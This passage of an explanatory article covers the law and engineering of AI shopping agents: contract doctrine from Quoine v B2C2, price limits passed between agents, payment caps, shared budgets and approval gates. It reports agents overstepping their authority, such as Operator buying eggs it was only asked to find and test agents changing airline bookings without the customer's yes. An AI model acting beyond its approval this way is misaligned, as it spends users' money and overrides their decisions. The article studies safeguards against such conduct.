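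Under section 14, two programs can make a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from the decision to program and use them. A buyer therefore can't escape the $495 purchase just because no person approved it. The comments on section 9 give the example of a computer that orders goods when stocks run low, where the order counts as the act of the person whose computer it is.

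Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose the laptop buyer orders directly from a shop's chatbot and types 10 instead of 1. The buyer can cancel if the chatbot gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, so this right doesn't apply if the shop showed a confirmation page first. The buyer must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

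This rule does not cover an assistant that writes $500 instead of $480, for two reasons. First, the right to cancel covers errors by individuals, and the comments describe an electronic agent's error as a system error, which falls under other rules. Second, Section 10 as a whole concerns messages between the parties to a deal. The faulty brief went from one of the buyer's programs to another, and the seller received exactly the message that the second agent sent.

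Another part of section 10 applies when both sides have agreed on a procedure to detect errors in their messages. If only one side follows it, that side can cancel if the procedure would have caught the error. For example, a marketplace could require a seller's system to compare every accepted price with a limit that the buyer has registered. If the seller skipped the comparison, the buyer would have an argument for canceling the $495 deal, although a court might still decide that the error was in the brief and not in a message between the parties.

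Everything else falls to the general law of mistake. The drafters left that law unchanged, along with the rest of ordinary contract law.

### When is a computer's bad deal a mistake?

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo a deal between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded with automated software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Offers on Quoine's exchange gradually dwindled. Two customers had traded with borrowed funds, and Quoine's system classed them as unable to cover their loans. It then automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best price available.

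That price came from B2C2. Its programmer had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether for the software to use if the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority of the court held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by canceling them. The two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, but not about the terms of the trades. Even if they had been mistaken about the terms, Quoine would have had to show that B2C2 knew about the mistake, or at least that it should have known and had acted unconscionably.

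A program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so the court examined what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software and what he learned before the trades. It accepted that he had added the fallback mainly for protection, not to exploit other traders' errors. The judges also refused to ask what the parties would have agreed to if they had met just before the trade, because both sides had given up the chance to check each trade before it went through when they chose automated trading.

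The laptop buyer's case would be even weaker. A seller who gets $495 for a laptop listed at $580 has no reason to suspect an error. Both sides also understood the price the same way, and the buyer's mistake was about the instructions behind the offer. The Singapore judgment doesn't bind American courts, but a buyer would struggle to win on these facts under any rule that depends on what the seller knew. Hardly anyone would sue over a $15 overpayment anyway, so the buyer bears the loss.

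### Where the law on AI agents is unsettled

The court in Quoine relied on the fact that the trading software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The software could do only what its programmer had written, so it made sense to look at what he knew. But the developers of a language model don't write a rule for each deal, and the same brief can lead to different prices on different days. The judgment doesn't settle whether a court should then look at what the developer knew, what the firm that set up the shopping service knew, or what the person who gave the instructions knew.

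The drafters' 1999 comments on the American Act anticipate this problem. They note that programs might one day learn from experience and change their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the term "electronic agent" accordingly, but they do not say what that interpretation should be.

Treating an AI agent as a tool often leads to the same result as treating it like a human agent. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had only asked it to find them, the shop could have argued that he was responsible for his tool, or that he had given the agent apparent authority by logging it in to an account with a stored credit card.

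Whether the law treats the second agent like a human agent or as a tool matters more when the seller knows the limit. Suppose the second agent tells a shop's AI agent that it can't go above $480, then accepts $495. If the law treats it like a human agent, the buyer can argue that the shop had no reason to believe it had authority to pay $495. If the law treats it as a tool, the $495 is the buyer's own offer, and the buyer has to prove a mistake that the shop knew about.

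Both arguments are harder to make if no person at the shop read the conversation. Only the shop's program received the message about the $480, and a court would have to decide whether that means the shop knew what it said. In Quoine, the judges looked at what the people behind the software knew. A shop could use that approach to argue that it did not know the limit, even though its agent had received it in plain words.

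## How can a limit be passed on without being weakened?

A buyer who overpays because of a bad brief will rarely get the money back, so it is better to stop the purchase from happening. Suppose the laptop buyer's assistant writes this:

"Please find the buyer a new laptop, delivered by 12 June. They'd like to pay about $420 and can go up to $480 with delivery, but check with them if it's over $450. It can't be refurbished."

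The brief includes all the limits, and a good model would probably follow them. But it's unclear whether the $450 includes delivery, who can raise a limit, or what to do if every seller wants more than $480. If the assistant had forgotten a sentence, a reader couldn't tell from the rest of the text.

The assistant could fill in a form instead:

| Field | Entry | Change it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
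| Never pay more than | 480.00 | Omission, softening |
| Currency | US dollars | Changed number |
| The total includes | Laptop, delivery and sales tax | Changed scope |
| Price to aim for | 420.00 | Changed role |
| Ask the buyer above | 450.00, for the same total | Omission, changed role |
| Do not buy | Refurbished machines | Omission |
| Deadline | Delivered by 6 p.m. on 12 June, New York time | Omission, changed scope |
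| Who may change a limit | Only the buyer, for every limit | Softening |
| If no offer meets every limit | Stop, and tell the buyer by 9 June | Softening |

A program can reject a form with an empty field much more easily than a paragraph with a missing detail. The form also makes the assistant ask whether the $480 includes sales tax, because the buyer never said and the assistant needs the answer to fill in the third field.

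The assistant can't add "ideally" to a field that accepts only a number. But if the form has a notes field, the assistant can still write "$480 is flexible" in it, so the form should state that notes can't override the other fields. The last two fields, like the responsible person and the fallback in Sun and colleagues' scheme, also guard against softening.

None of these fields stops the assistant from writing $500 instead of $480. The best protection is for the buyer to type the figure once and for a program to copy it into every later brief, so that no model restates it. If the buyer gives the figure in conversation, a program can check that the number on the form also appears in the buyer's message. This check would catch $500 but miss a swap of $450 and $480, because the buyer mentioned both.

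The buyer can catch a swap by reading the form. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires such a check for purchases made in the user's absence. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user must approve it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* turns the user's conditions into a signed record that sellers and payment firms can check. However, the shopping agent drafts the record's contents, and the standard does not yet cover passing the record to another agent.

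No published experiment appears to have compared a form with a paragraph for passing on a price limit. Keeping separate fields helped in Sun and colleagues' experiments but didn't protect every restriction. In Eliav's tests, the layout of a list rarely mattered much. A form's main advantage is probably that software can check it.

### Payments that fail above the limit

Software can also enforce the limit when the agent tries to pay. The agent has no card of its own and must send each payment to a separate program, which adds up the charges and rejects the payment if the total is over $480. A seller can't change that result by persuading the agent.

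Much depends on where the program gets its cap. The table shows how such a program would handle the five deals from the first section that altered briefs allowed.

| Change in the brief | Deal | Cap of $480 set by the buyer | Cap copied from the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | $510 | Stops it | Lets it through, as there is no figure to copy |
| Softening | $495 | Stops it | Stops it only if the program treats "ideally" as binding |
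| Changed number | $498 | Stops it | Lets it through, with a cap of $500 |
| Changed scope | $475 plus $25 delivery | Stops it if the cap covers all charges for the order | Lets it through, as delivery doesn't count |
| Changed role | $480 | Lets it through | Lets it through |

A cap taken directly from the buyer can stop four of the five deals, but a cap copied from the brief repeats most of the brief's errors.

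The check also has to happen before the payment. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 cases in which AI agents ran over budget, including one in which a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. These cases concern the cost of running the agents, such as charges for calls to a language model, rather than purchases. Khan collected them by searching for failures in public reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so they don't show how often agents overspend.

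In one of Khan's experiments, five common ways of limiting an agent all let it exceed a spending cap in 30 out of 30 runs. Some limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and others checked the cost only after each call. A program that set aside a cautious estimate of the cost before each call never exceeded the cap. Purchases are easier for a program to check, because a shop normally states the price before payment.

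*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a fuller system for agents that pay with cryptocurrency. Before approving a payment, it checks the amount, the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether the agent has paid before, the balance that would remain, and total spending over the day, week and month. It reads the details from the payment itself, so an agent can't get a $510 payment through by describing it as $470. If a payment fails a check, the system refers it to the owner.

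The owner also has to approve changes that loosen the rules. Raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding one new recipient requires only ordinary confirmation. But if several rules apply to an agent, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If a buyer adds a $460 limit without removing the old $480 one, the agent can still pay $478.

These protections work only if the agent has no other way to pay. The agent that bought eggs for a journalist had access to accounts with stored cards, so it could have bypassed a separate payment program. AESP has working code and 208 software tests, but Wang has planned, not yet run, the experiments that would measure how many unauthorized payments it blocks and how many legitimate ones it delays.

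### Withholding the power to buy

An approval threshold needs a different kind of control, because the agent may accept $465 once the buyer agrees. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tests a software library that gives a model only the actions allowed at the current stage of a task. With this design, an agent buying a laptop could search and bargain but would have no way to accept $465 until the buyer agreed.

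Sikaroudi tested the Concordat library on 50 simulated airline tasks in which the agent had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The first time the agent asked, the customer refused to say yes and told it to stop asking. A standard agent using GPT-4.1 made changes without a yes in 13 of the 50 tasks, and one using Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. With Concordat, neither model made any changes without a yes.

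The zero was guaranteed, because the library and the scoring used the same test for a yes. It is more informative to look at how often the standard agents made unapproved changes, and the benchmark's own scoring mostly didn't penalize them. In the first set of runs with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unapproved change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

The test for a yes was also crude. It checked for words such as "yes" or "yeah", so it would accept "yes, but not that one". A button showing the laptop and its full price would be safer.

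### One budget for several agents

Suppose the assistant sends two agents to different sellers and gives each a correct brief with a limit of $480. Each finds a good offer and accepts it. The buyer now has two laptops and may have spent as much as $960, although neither agent broke its limit.

A signed limit doesn't cap total spending on its own. In *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), an agent that delegates work issues a signed permission with a spending ceiling, which the next agent can lower but not raise. The check doesn't keep a running total, so two permissions for $480 each would both pass. Prakash leaves tracking the total to other software.

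The usual solution is to subtract each share from the budget of the agent that gives it out. If an assistant with a budget of B gives shares b₁, b₂, …, bₙ to n agents, the shares must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

An assistant that gives all $480 to the first agent has nothing left for the second. Concordat and AESP both subtract shares this way. AESP also deducts the second agent's spending from the first agent's budget, so the group can't exceed the original amount. But it keeps a separate limit for each currency, so an agent with $480 in each of two digital currencies could still spend both.

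The subtraction can itself go wrong. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative shares, so an agent with $480 that gave away −$100 would have ended up with

480 − (−100) = $580.

Version 0.0.4 fixed this, along with a second error that let agents keep running after their dollar budget was gone. Sikaroudi's airline tests didn't involve splitting a budget, so they are not evidence that this part works. The library also has no price data, so the application that uses it has to report each dollar spent.

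Splitting a $480 budget into $240 for each of two agents prevents overspending, but leaves neither with enough to buy the laptop. The agents can instead share the $480, with each required to reserve the money before accepting an offer. A lock lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, so they can't both reserve the same money.

Khan compared these arrangements by having three agents each make one call to a language model. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), and the versions with a lock or separate shares required 31 units to be available before each call.

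| Arrangement | Total budget | Calls made | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so each saw enough money and went ahead. Each version's result was the same in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error arises but not how often it would occur in practice.

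For a single laptop, the lock is the better choice. Both agents can bargain, but only the first to reserve the money can buy. Equal shares would suit a firm that has $960 for two laptops, with $480 for each agent. But if one agent pays only $430, the other can't use the remaining $50 unless the first returns it.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Suppose one agent pays $460 for a laptop, but the shop's reply never arrives. After an hour, the system marks the payment as failed and makes the money available again. The other agent buys a laptop for $450. Then the first shop confirms its order, and the buyer has spent $910.

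Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, use a budget for two payments to analyze this problem. Two agents may make one payment each. The first agent makes its payment, and the second sends a payment but gets no reply. The system refunds the unanswered payment, the first agent spends the refund, and then the unanswered payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although every subtraction was correct.

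Waiting longer doesn't help the buyer tell whether the shop never got the order or its reply is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened. The table shows what happens to the buyer's $480 during the purchase.

| Event | Available | Reserved, payment not sent | Outcome unknown | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | $480 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
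| The agent chooses a $460 offer | $20 | $460 | $0 | $0 |
| The agent sends the payment and gets no reply | $20 | $0 | $460 | $0 |
| The shop confirms the order | $20 | $0 | $0 | $460 |

Each row adds up to $480. If the agent crashes before sending the payment, the system can safely release the $460. If the payment may already have been sent, the system releases the money only if the shop proves that it did not accept the order and can't accept it later.

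Zhu and Wang tested the design in two ways. First, they used software to check every possible sequence of events in a small model with two agents and two units of budget, and found no overspending. When they changed the model to refund money after a timeout, the software found a sequence that overspent. Second, they ran a small prototype through ten cases with crashes, lost replies and late payments, and it stayed within budget each time. The tests involved no language models or real purchases, and the prototype did not transfer money between agents' separate accounts.

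The design also requires a shop to recognize repeated requests as the same order, report the order's status and never charge more than the reserved amount. If the shop can't do all three, the buyer's $460 could stay blocked past 12 June. In that case, phoning the shop would be better than relying on a guess by the software.

Even a perfect implementation enforces only the budgets the assistant sets. If the assistant sets up two separate $480 budgets instead of dividing one between the agents, the system will enforce both, and the agents can spend $960.

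### What a spending cap cannot do

A cap doesn't make an agent bargain, because the payment program will approve $479 even if the seller would have accepted $400. The approval threshold helps a little, because the buyer sees any offer above $450 and can tell the agent to keep trying. At lower prices, the buyer has to rely on the target price and the agent's skill.

Software enforces a wrong number just as strictly as a right one. If the assistant sets the cap at $500 when the buyer's actual limit is lower, the record will still show a $498 purchase as within the limit, which may make the buyer less likely to question it. If the cap is too low, the software will reject good offers.

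A ban on refurbished machines is harder to enforce than a price limit because sellers describe such machines in different ways. A program that searches for "refurbished" would miss a laptop listed as "renewed" and might reject a new one listed as "not refurbished". It could instead check the condition the seller entered for the product, but then it relies on the seller to be accurate. A person or a model has to judge the unclear cases. AP2 lets a seller bring the user back to confirm the purchase if the seller is unsure whether it can meet the request.

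The buyer could replace the ban with a rule that software can check, such as a list of shops that sell only new machines. AESP's list of permitted recipients could enforce that rule, but the agent would miss good offers from other shops. Software can also compare the promised delivery date with 12 June, but it can't ensure that the parcel arrives by then.

A payment cap doesn't keep the limit secret either, as Dylan Liu's test of a check in code showed, but it can reduce what the bargaining agent needs to know. If the payment program holds the $480 limit and the brief gives the agent only the $450 threshold, the agent can't reveal the true maximum. The agent would send any offer above $450 to the program, which would reject those above $480 and pass the rest to the buyer.

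### Strict limits and lost deals

A correct cap on the full price doesn't make the laptop buyer miss any good deals. Buyers miss good deals when approvals arrive too late, when shares of a budget are too small, or when money is held for uncertain payments.

AESP, for example, cancels a request for approval after 30 minutes by default. If the buyer always answered too late, the agent's ceiling would in effect be $450. In the earlier example of a seller who names one price, that ceiling cost the laptop buyer only about $2 per order but the freelance designer about $35. The designer should therefore set the approval threshold close to $480 or allow much more time to answer.

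Asking the buyer for approval more often can also make each answer less careful. Wang warns that a person who gets 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading them, and AESP does not yet limit how many an agent can send. Lowering the approval threshold from $450 to $400 would make the agent ask about nearly every laptop worth considering, instead of just the unusual offers.

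It also matters how the agent behaves when it is blocked. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 of 128 airline runs and the standard agent completed 112, a difference that could be due to chance. In 13 runs, only the standard agent succeeded. In 11 of those, the Concordat agent had handed the customer to a human after failing to get a yes, while the standard agent had broken the rule.

Sikaroudi then told the Concordat agent to explain that it needed a clear yes, restate the change and ask again. With those instructions and GPT-4.1, it completed 22 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 for the standard agent. The model had also changed, so the instructions may not explain the improvement, but they take very little effort to add. The laptop form could include a similar instruction for the agent to keep talking to other shops and ask the seller to hold the offer while it waits for an answer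 about $465.
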